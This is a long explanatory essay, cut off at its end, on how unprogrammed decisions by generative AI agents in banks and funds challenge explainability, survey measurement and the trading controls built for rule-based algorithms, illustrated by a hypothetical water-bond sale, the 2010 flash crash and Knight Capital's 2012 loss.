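# Financial stability and generative AI decisions that no one programmed and managers cannot explain

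## What is an unprogrammed decision, and why does it concern financial supervisors?

Banks, insurers and investment funds have let computers make decisions for decades, and for most of that time the computers followed rules that people had written. Developers instead train generative models on large amounts of data to produce new text, code or other output. When such a model recommends a loan or places a trade without anyone having written a rule for the case, it makes an unprogrammed decision, which follows from its training and instructions. These decisions concern supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, because supervisors have always relied on firms being able to explain their actions.

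Suppose a pension fund hands a portfolio of corporate bonds to an AI agent, a generative model with tools for reading news, looking up prices and sending orders. Its instructions are to keep the portfolio within risk limits and to reduce holdings whose credit quality is getting worse. The agent sells £40 million of a water company's bonds, although no rating agency has downgraded the company and the holding was within every limit. When the trustees ask why the agent sold, the fund manager can show them the instructions, a log of the documents the agent fetched, the sell order, and a paragraph the agent wrote about the company's refinancing costs.

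The model generated this well-written explanation in the same way as it generated the sell order. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) calls such a rationale "another model output, not a guaranteed transcript" of the computation behind the answer. So the manager cannot tell the trustees whether refinancing costs influenced the sale, or whether the agent would treat the next water company the same way.

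The case is invented and somewhat ahead of current practice. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

### Who wrote the rule?

A rule-based algorithm acts on conditions that a person wrote down. For the water company's bond, the rule might be to sell the whole holding if the rating falls below BBB. The same input always gives the same action, and the manager can explain a sale by pointing to the rule. Banks have long used programs like this for loan approval and treasury operations. RMA's *Explainability Challenges Are a Growing Concern for Bank Governance of AI*, an article from an association of bank risk managers, notes that human experts defined the rules, so developers and users could easily interpret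 the results.

A statistical model splits the work between a person and the data. Take logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. An analyst picks the variables, say the share of income that goes on debt (d) and the number of missed payments (m), and picks the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·d + c·m))

A computer, not the analyst, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the record of past loans. Suppose they are −4, 3 and 0.9, and the bank refuses anyone whose p is above 20%. An applicant who spends half their income on debt and has missed two payments has a p of about 33%, so the bank refuses the loan. With one missed payment, p would have been about 17% and the bank would have lent. That is a complete explanation of the refusal, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Nobody wrote the number 0.9, but a person decided what to count,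 how to combine it and what cutoff to use.

Machine learning changes this arrangement only in part. A neural network also consists of inputs and fitted numbers, but it may have millions or billions of these numbers, arranged in many layers, and a reader usually can't interpret any single one. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes such algorithms as learning to classify and predict without anyone spelling out the underlying rules. Still, a bank's credit network normally estimates one thing that a person chose, the likelihood of default, and a person still writes the rule that turns the estimate into a refusal.

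With a generative model, there may be no written rule for the decision. A fund might ask the model, in ordinary English, what to do about a bond. Nobody has listed the variables, since anything in the documents might affect the answer, and nobody has set a formula for credit quality or a threshold for selling. The output may be "sell half" or "wait for the accounts", even though nobody had considered those options.

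The instructions leave part of the decision to the model, even though a person wrote them in English and they might be called a rule. "Reduce holdings whose credit quality is getting worse" does not settle whether to sell the water bonds, because the model has to decide what counts as worse and how much worse is enough. A fund could put the BBB rule in the instructions word for word. The model would then probably follow it, whereas a program written to apply the rule could not do otherwise.

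An AI agent runs the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch the company's latest accounts. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next request. This continues until the model outputs an order or a statement that the job is done. Because each step changes the input to the next, two runs that differ in a single search result can end in different trades. The £40 million sale may be the last of twenty unprogrammed decisions, most of them about what to read. High-frequency trading has long relied on programs that trade on their own, but according to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI agents differ from those programs in the intelligence and planning ability of the advanced language models they are built on.

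### How a language model comes to act

The generative models that matter most here are large language models, which developers train to predict text. They split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the model a passage with the next token hidden. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the passage is "the central bank raised interest", the hidden token is "rates", and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the usual measure of error is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. The training program adjusts each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text. GPT-3, an early large language model, had around 175 billion parameters, according to RMA.

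Any ability the finished model has to work with water companies' accounts comes from learning patterns that helped it predict text. Nothing in the procedure is specifically about water companies. According to a leading explanation reported by Aldasoro and colleagues, training produces an internal representation of the world, which the model can use to answer all sorts of questions. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Since late 2024, as Breeden notes, they have also trained models explicitly to reason through requests, so many models now produce written reasoning before they answer.

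The pension fund usually buys access to a finished model instead of doing any of this itself. It writes a prompt, which contains the instructions and any accompanying documents. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice normally involves some chance, so the same prompt can give different answers on different days.

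A trustee might want to look up what the agent does when a company's refinancing costs rise. The prompt has no instruction for this case, and the training data contain much writing about refinancing but no instruction for this fund. The parameters and the prompt together determine the probability of each answer, but the parameters are a very long list of numbers. Brunnermeier points out that engineers can record every step of the calculation and often still cannot turn the record into a causal account that would help anyone make a decision. In practice, someone has to run the model on a case to find out what it does. Even then, the result may not hold, because the model's behaviour can change with the wording of the prompt, with retraining and with the setting in which a firm uses it.

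A human trader's rule is not written down anywhere either. In an earlier speech, *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) acknowledges that people also decide in ways that are complex, opaque and hard to explain. Breeden says the difference is that a firm or a court can hold a person to account. That accountability establishes who is responsible for a trader's decisions, but it does not make them easier to understand.

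### Explainable, transparent, predictable

Complaints about "black boxes" tend to combine several different problems. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists predictability, explainability and transparency separately among the challenges that complex models pose. The three are worth distinguishing because a firm can have any one of them without the others.

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, defines explainability roughly as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and adds that large language models are often difficult to explain. Brunnermeier also requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the output, and relevant to the decision at hand. The paragraph on refinancing costs would meet the looser definition, but nobody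 knows whether it meets Brunnermeier's stricter one.

Transparency concerns how the developer built the system. If a developer published a language model's parameters, training data and all its code, the fund could inspect everything but would still be unable to explain the sale of the water bonds or predict the next sale well.

Predictability means that people can tell in advance what the system will do. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Doctors knew from observation and statistics what it did, but the deeper scientific explanation came only in 1971 and did not change how they prescribed it. Aspirin's makers knew how to make the drug, but a bank may not know how a credit score is produced if it buys the score from a vendor who keeps the model secret. If the score has led to refusals for the same kind of applicant for ten years, the bank can still predict the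 next refusal quite well without any explanation or transparency.

Brunnermeier uses the board game Go as an example of explanation without prediction. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a thirty-seventh move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. They later worked out why it was strong from the position on the board, without needing to know how DeepMind had built the program. Brunnermeier treats this as solving the puzzle, but I think the commentators explained only why the move was good, not what caused the program to choose it. Similarly, an analyst might show next month that selling the water bonds was wise, but the manager would be no closer to knowing why the agent sold them.

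A supervisor may need an explanation of a model's decisions even when the model seems predictable. Aspirin could be used without an explanation because, as Brunnermeier notes, its effects are stable and a drug does not adapt or strategise. A trading system may lack that stability. Brunnermeier imagines one that a firm trains to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain most when rates fall, so the system may have learned just to hold them. Its record would look excellent and very predictable until rates rose. A portfolio with a duration of 15 (the standard measure of sensitivity to rates) would then lose roughly 15% of its value for each percentage point that yields rose, and the system would go on holding it. Someone who knew why the system bought those bonds could have foreseen the loss, which the track record alone would not have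 revealed.

### From one fund to the financial system

Financial stability is the financial system's ability to keep providing credit, payments and insurance through shocks. The Bank of England's test is whether the system absorbs shocks or amplifies them. The definition does not require every firm to survive, so a fund that loses money on water bonds does not by itself threaten financial stability.

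Authorities therefore supervise at two levels. Microprudential supervision assesses whether each firm is safe and sound. At this level, the bond sale is a question of model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Macroprudential supervision assesses the system as a whole, because well-run firms can make it fragile when they all do the same thing at once.

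The US stock market crash of October 1987 is the standard example, though it did not involve modern AI. Many institutions followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which programs with fully readable rules sold automatically once prices fell below a set level. Each institution did this to limit its own losses, but together their sales pushed prices down, which set off more sales. Aldasoro and colleagues report that observers attributed the crash, the largest one-day percentage fall on record, in large part to this dynamic.

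What, then, do generative models add? The supervisors' concern comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. Firms delegate decisions to generative models.
2. Nobody can say reliably why these models decide as they do.
3. Errors can therefore spread before anyone can diagnose them.

The first premise is about how far firms have gone, which can be checked by counting. The second depends on the word "reliably", because a firm can often find out which inputs mattered, but such partial explanations may miss problems. *Lack of explainability*, part of a risk framework from FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, warns that opacity can conceal errors and biases that did not show up in development or testing.

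The third premise depends on an unstated assumption that errors can spread between firms. An error that nobody understands can stay inside one firm for years without affecting others. To spread, it needs a route, such as a model that many firms share or a market in which one firm's sales move another's prices. Officials have identified such routes. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported in November that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr had warned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in the same month what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International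 Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many systems reacting in parallel.

As 1987 shows, none of this spreading requires opacity, but opacity prevents supervisors from diagnosing the cause. If thirty funds run agents on the same model, all thirty might sell water bonds on the same afternoon. If the agents have noticed that the water companies are in trouble, the price ought to fall and the authorities should probably let it. If the model has misread a change in accounting rules, the authorities should want the selling to stop. A supervisor who calls the thirty managers will get the instructions each gave its agent and a sensible paragraph about refinancing costs, but these won't show whether the model was right. Breeden raised the same difficulty about a model that rates sub-prime mortgages as low-risk, since it may have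 made an error or found a pattern that older methods missed.

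## How much do generative models already decide in finance?

Most large banks now use generative models, but few financial firms let one make a trade, send a payment or settle a customer's case without a person's approval. So the first premise, that firms delegate decisions to these models, holds today mainly for small decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from firms' own answers to surveys, and the results differ widely because the surveys count different things.

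### From older AI to generative models

The Bank of England surveys firms every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers and behave in markets. Their third survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous.

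Those two figures cover all kinds of AI. Only 17% of the uses ran on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Older systems, such as neural networks that score loans or flag suspicious card payments, probably made a large share of the automated decisions.

The Bank of England published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. The kind of AI had changed more than the number of users, with generative AI now making up 56% of reported systems. "Foundation model" and "generative AI" are not quite the same category, and the regulators warn that the respondents and scope also changed between surveys, but a rise from about a sixth to more than half is probably too large for those differences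 to explain.

The picture in the euro area is similar. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) covers a 30 September speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB). Nearly nine in ten of the area's significant banks, the large ones the ECB supervises directly, already use generative AI. But a bank counts as a user whether its staff summarise emails with a chatbot or a model approves its mortgages.

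### Who makes the decision?

The table sorts the uses by who decides, returning to the example of the pension fund's £40 million of water bonds. It shows four arrangements alongside the answers of the 105 UK firms that completed the full 2026 survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

| Who decides | What happens to the water bonds | UK firms with such agents |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with a draft or research from the model | The model summarises the company's accounts and the manager decides what to do | 80%, counting this row and the next together as "decision support" |
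| A person, who approves or refuses the model's recommendation | The model proposes selling £40 million and the manager clicks "approve" | Included in the 80% above |
| The model, within limits | The agent sells up to £5 million a day and must ask before selling more | 46% have agents that act within predefined rules; 22% have agents that need approval for certain actions |
| The model, freely | The agent sells all £40 million and the manager reads about it afterwards | 2% |

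The percentages overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The 2% in the last row is about two firms. It is not comparable with the 2% in the 2024 survey, which was a share of AI uses, not of firms.

Drafting and research are the most common uses. The Bank of England, for example, has given its staff off-the-shelf AI assistants for summarising, taking notes and writing code, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Among the firms in the survey, the most widespread agents were also for office productivity and coding.

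Using generative AI to write code blurs the line between rule-based and unprogrammed decisions. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a bank's loan program and changes the cutoff for refusing a loan from 20% to 18%, and an engineer approves the change along with forty others. The program still follows a readable rule, but no person chose the number. A survey would record the agent as a productivity tool.

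Big trading firms mostly let AI make recommendations but leave the decision to buy or sell to people. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that relays a Financial Times report of 13 November.

The insurer Allianz handles claims for spoiled food with a system of seven specialised agents, which Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* gives as an example of commercial use. This case is harder to classify because the category depends on who has permission to release the money. With the same seven agents, the system only recommends if an employee signs off each payment, but acts within limits if it pays small claims by itself.

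Messages to customers are the clearest use at the third level. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms use agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. An agent acts on its own when it answers a question about overdraft fees and no employee reads the reply first. A wrong answer may cost that customer money, but it is unlikely to affect the bank's other creditors.

There is no comparable named example of agents acting freely. Even within limits, firms are reluctant to hand over the activities that matter most to financial stability. No more than 9% of the firms, about nine, expected to use agents for any one sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

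According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy but that agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. An agent with discretion over a strategy may still lack permission to trade. It might choose which price patterns to test and which to discard, then leave the orders to a person or a conventional program. Lagarde also cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Because this figure combines recommendations and trades, the share of managers who let AI make trades may be well below 5%.

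### Why do the surveys disagree?

Other surveys suggest far more autonomy. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. These figures imply that about 58% of all financial firms have autonomous agents, compared with the 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey. The most likely reason for the gap is that "autonomy" can mean different things. An agent that sorts incoming invoices without human approval is autonomous in one sense, but it doesn't manage the firm's money.

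The meaning of "use" varies just as much. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey from a research centre in Cambridge in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* covers what appears to be the same survey, but describes the "over half" as experimenting, with only around 21% past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon expects this smaller group to be mostly fintechs (young technology-based finance companies) with products built for finance, which contain enough regulatory rules and risk thresholds for firms to trust them with well-defined, repetitive tasks, the category the table calls action within limits.

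Survey results also depend on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites AI adoption rates of 21% from a general business survey in early 2025 and about 75% from the Bank and FCA survey of 2024. The first covers real estate as well as finance. Across the economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so the mix of firms in a sample can change the result considerably. The higher figure is probably more useful for assessing financial stability, even if it describes the typical small firm badly, because trouble at a large bank can spread much further than trouble at a small broker.

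These figures are percentages of firms, and don't measure the number of decisions or the money that depends on them. A firm whose only autonomous agent reorders office supplies adds as much to the 2% as a firm whose agent manages a £50 billion portfolio. To judge the risk to the financial system, a supervisor would want to know what share of trading, lending or payments goes through agents at each level, which can't be calculated from these percentages.

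### The Bank of England's judgement

The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden rejected that description in the letter of 1 April 2026. She wrote that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But she said the risk was likely to grow, potentially quickly, because firms increasingly intended to deploy these systems. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

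The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, gives more detail on both payments and markets. Innovation in payment agents was already rapid, but there were open questions about who authorised a payment and who is liable when it goes wrong. Like Breeden, the report describes trading firms as keeping autonomous AI mostly to lower-risk work. Going further is difficult partly because firms find it hard to predict, test and limit what such a system does when market conditions can change quickly.

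According to the same report, this restraint could end if AI systems begin to outperform traditional models in tests, and firms may then rely on them more directly for trading and portfolio decisions. The change could be quick, because an agent that already prepares orders for a manager's approval can send them itself once someone changes its permissions. Low autonomy today is therefore weak evidence that autonomy will be low next year, particularly if a few firms go first and do well.

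Business Quarter reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited. The Committee added that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. The survey published a month earlier supports its assessment of current use, since few firms were letting agents trade or make payments. That assessment is also compatible with the FCA's *The Mills Review*, according to which firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

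### Decisions that the surveys do not count

A firm can report only the uses it knows about. Suppose a credit analyst pastes a borrower's accounts into a chatbot on a personal phone, asks whether the loan looks safe, and copies the answer into a memo for the credit committee. A generative model has influenced a lending decision, and the bank has no record of it. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. A policy may forbid using a chatbot this way, but a bank that does not check will not learn how often its staff do it.

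Products bought from vendors cause a similar problem. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. Among systems that firms classed as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Firms know that these systems contain AI but often know little else about them. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and that 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances about safety. Some products will be missing from the count. A vendor could add a language model to a compliance package in a routine update, and a bank that bought the package years ago might go on listing it as ordinary software.

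Some decisions happen outside the firms that the Bank and the FCA survey. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank learns about AI at market participants it does not regulate through ad hoc meetings, which cannot produce percentages like those for regulated firms. Customers may also use AI agents, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted automated access to customer accounts by third parties. If thousands of savers let their agents move cash to whichever bank pays the most interest, a bank could lose deposits quickly even if it had delegated no decisions to AI itself, and a survey of its AI systems would not reveal that risk.

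The boundary between recommending and deciding is also less firm than it looks in the table. A loan officer might have to approve 200 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour day, with less than two and a half minutes for each. After a few months without an obvious mistake, the officer may approve nearly all of them unread. The bank would still truthfully report that it uses the model for decision support, just as it would if the officer studied every file. The pressure on human approval will grow with the number of agents. In remarks quoted by Banking Exchange, Breeden told central bankers in June that relying on a person to approve every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

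## Why do controls built for rule-based algorithms not carry over?

If people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes, a firm has to rely on controls that work without human approval. Trading firms already have such controls for rule-based algorithms, and regulations in the EU and the US require them. Some, such as limits on order size, would work just as well on an agent because they apply to an order regardless of what produced it. But many others depend on someone being able to read the rule before release and on the program behaving afterward as it did in testing, and an agent meets neither condition.

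### How firms control a trading rule

Suppose the pension fund's manager writes a rule for corporate bonds: sell 10% if the rating falls below BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. In the EU, a program that trades on this rule would come under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm.

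RTS 6 requires a firm to have clear methods for designing, testing and approving an algorithm before release. In practice this usually means a written specification and a second programmer who reviews the code. Writing the specification reveals that the manager's rule could mean selling 10% once or selling 10% every day that the rating stays low. On the daily reading, the fund would sell more than half the holding in seven trading days. The manager meant once, so "once" goes into the specification, and the reviewer can check the code against it.

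The firm then tests the program in an environment separate from live trading. It has to make sure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. For this rule, the firm can test the trigger completely. A scale of 22 grades, from AAA down to D, allows 462 moves from one grade to another. The program should sell after 120 of these and do nothing after the other 342, and a computer can try them all in a second. Someone appointed by senior management then authorises the release.

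Pre-trade limits add protection in case the program is still wrong. Under RTS 6, the firm must block orders at prices outside a set range, orders of unusual size, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. It also needs a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on. If the bond program lost its record of having sold, the throttle would stop it from selling again and again.

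The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) concentrates on these limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with access to exchanges. They must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for a customer or the firm itself, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a fund that trades through the broker cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

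Once the program is running, RTS 6 also requires change control. If someone changes 10% to 20%, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have a kill switch that cancels any or all of its open orders. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, a single decision should be enough to use it.

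Firms apply these controls unevenly, even to programs they can mostly read. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the FCA reviewed algorithmic trading firms in 2025 and found that all of them had pre-trade controls, but that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for them. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* adds that simulation testing was often unsophisticated and that some firms had no formal documented procedures for releasing algorithms.

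### Two failures with readable causes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official report on this "flash crash" that September, and Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

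Under this instruction, the program would sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 5,400 after a minute in which 60,000 were traded. That makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few buyers who would keep the contracts had appeared. The price fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. After the pause, prices steadied and then began to recover.

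Firms' own controls made a second part of the crash worse. Many automated systems that traded individual shares paused after large price moves so that staff could check what was happening. With so many paused, and some firms then withdrawing from the market altogether, a few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all.

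The investigators could identify exactly what was unusual about the program. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the sale on 6 May.

The cause of the crash was still disputed. Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concludes that "there was no one culprit". *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of individual trades to argue that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last available contracts ahead of slower traders. In 2015 US authorities accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing deceptive orders on the day of the crash. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* replied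 that the alleged orders, worth $170–200 million, were too small to have caused it alone. A readable program doesn't explain a whole market, but it does show which rules one firm's computer was following and which condition was missing.

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent out a customer's order in smaller pieces, and a counter stopped it once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the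 new code to only seven of the eight servers, so on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with this setting activated the old code on the eighth server. Without the counter, the code kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion.

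Knight's engineers could read the code, but that did not help them much that morning. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A limit could have contained the loss without anyone finding the cause. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the market access rule.

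The readable code was more useful after the failure. The SEC could identify the function, the server and the year of the untested change, and anyone could check that deleting Power Peg from all eight servers would prevent a repeat.

### Giving the same job to an agent

Now suppose the manager replaces the rating rule with an AI agent and tells it to "protect the fund from credit deterioration". The firm could try to apply the same controls.

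| Control | "Sell 10% if the rating falls below BBB−" | "Protect the fund from credit deterioration" |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Sets the trigger, the amount and the number of sales | Sets a goal, leaving the trigger and the action to the model |
| Code review | A reviewer compares the code with the rule | A reviewer can read the instruction and the software around the model, but not a rule for selling |
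| Testing | 462 rating changes cover every case | Tests cover a sample of cases, and repeating one may give a different answer |
| Pre-trade limits | Block an order that is too large | Block the same order |
| Change control | The log shows every change to the rule | The log may miss changes to the model or to the way staff use it |
| Kill switch | Staff can use it when a sale breaks the rule | Staff can use it, but have no exact rule for spotting a bad sale |

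RTS 6 requires firms to make sure that an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way, but the first problem is that the manager hasn't said exactly what the agent should do. Even a clear short instruction can leave a lot open. In a simulated stock market, Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, told one language model only to be a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. The model received data on a share priced at $29. It divided the expected dividend of $1.40 by the interest rate of 5% to get a value of $28, and offered 1,000 of its 10,000 shares for sale at $29.50.

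The experiment's software required a valuation but left the formula, the number of shares and the asking price to the model. All of the model's choices look reasonable, but a tester could not tell whether 5,000 shares would have been an error, because there is nothing to check the number against. Lopez-Lira notes that this kind of trading, unlike classic algorithmic trading, has "no clear rules or objective function".

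The range of inputs also makes complete testing impossible. Even if an agent's decision to sell a bond depended on only 20 yes-or-no facts about the company, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The accounts and news articles it reads vary much more than that, and besides selling, it might buy insurance against default or email the company. The firm can test a few thousand realistic cases, but not everything the agent might read or do.

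### Why one good test is not enough

If the rating program sells correctly after one downgrade to BB+, it will do so after the next. An agent might pass a test and then fail the same test an hour later, because its answers depend partly on chance.

A firm can calculate how much to trust a series of tests. Suppose that in one case the agent makes a bad sale with probability q. The chance that n independent runs produce no bad sale is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q = 3% and n = 100. So after 100 runs without a bad sale, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the agent gets this case wrong less than 3% of the time. An agent that reviewed 250 bonds a day with a 3% error rate on each would still make seven or eight bad sales a day. The firm would need about 30,000 runs without a bad sale to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, and those runs would test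 only this one case.

Variation also builds up when an agent works in many steps. If each of 20 steps comes out the same way 98% of the time, all 20 will match in only about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). Many differences will be harmless, such as reading two articles in a different order, but some will change the trade.

The firm can reduce this variation by having the software always choose the most probable next token. The answers may still differ slightly, because computers that handle many requests at once can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Some rule-based programs also use chance, for instance to hide a large order by varying when they send the pieces, but a person has chosen what varies and by how much.

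The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting where people from banks, technology companies and universities discussed whether AI-driven markets pose new risks compared with algorithmic trading. Participants named non-determinism, or variation between runs on the same input, as an important difference from traditional systems, but the minutes give no measurement of it. A single figure would not be much help, because a model that only has to say whether a rating has changed will probably vary far less than one that has to decide how to protect a fund. A firm would need to run its own cases repeatedly on its own system and count how often the decision changes, ignoring differences in wording that leave the trade the same.

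### Changes that the log can miss

Editing an English sentence in an agent's instructions might change how it trades, whereas editing a comment in rule-based code does not. Lopez-Lira found that the trading agents were "very sensitive to their instructions" and that subtle variations in wording could systematically influence them. This sensitivity is useful up to a point, because the agents generally follow the strategy they are given, even when it loses money. But a manager might replace "credit deterioration" with "credit losses" because it sounds clearer. A company with falling profits and plenty of cash may be less creditworthy than last year and still repay every bond, so the agent might now keep bonds that it would have sold under the old wording.

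The firm can log that edit, but it also has to decide whether to test the agent again. In February 2026, the EU regulator ESMA issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the briefing calls for tests after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and a series of small changes can count as a large one. Read literally, this would cover almost every edit to an agent's instructions, but it would be hard to apply to the documents that the agent reads. If a water company's press office starts calling missed targets "revised timetables", the new wording could affect a trade even though no one at the fund has changed anything.

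Sometimes the model itself changes. The Bank of England's consortium discussed how firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice, and may know little about a model's design and update schedule. RTS 6 makes the firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. It also requires a record of who made and approved each material change. A fund that learns about a new version of its model from the vendor's website might know the date of the change, but little else that the record requires.

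A contract can solve part of this problem. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, which gives the fund time to test the next one. The fund would also need access to the old version after a failure. The SEC could reconstruct Knight's error from changes made over nine years, but if a vendor has withdrawn the model that sold the water bonds, the fund can't even rerun the decision to see how often the model would have made it.

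An agent's job can change without any change to the model or its instructions. Suppose the firm tests it on the bonds of British utilities, and six months later an analyst asks it about a Brazilian bank. The rating program would need new code to handle anything but a rating, and that code would prompt a review. The agent answers without new code or a review. It may answer well, but the tests on utilities provide little evidence that it will.

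Most of RTS 6's rules on testing and approval apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution, so they may not cover an agent that recommends trades to a manager who places them by hand. If the firm later lets the agent send the orders itself, the rules apply, but the staff who change the permission may not think of it as releasing a trading algorithm, because they have been using the same agent for months.

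### Limits on orders still work

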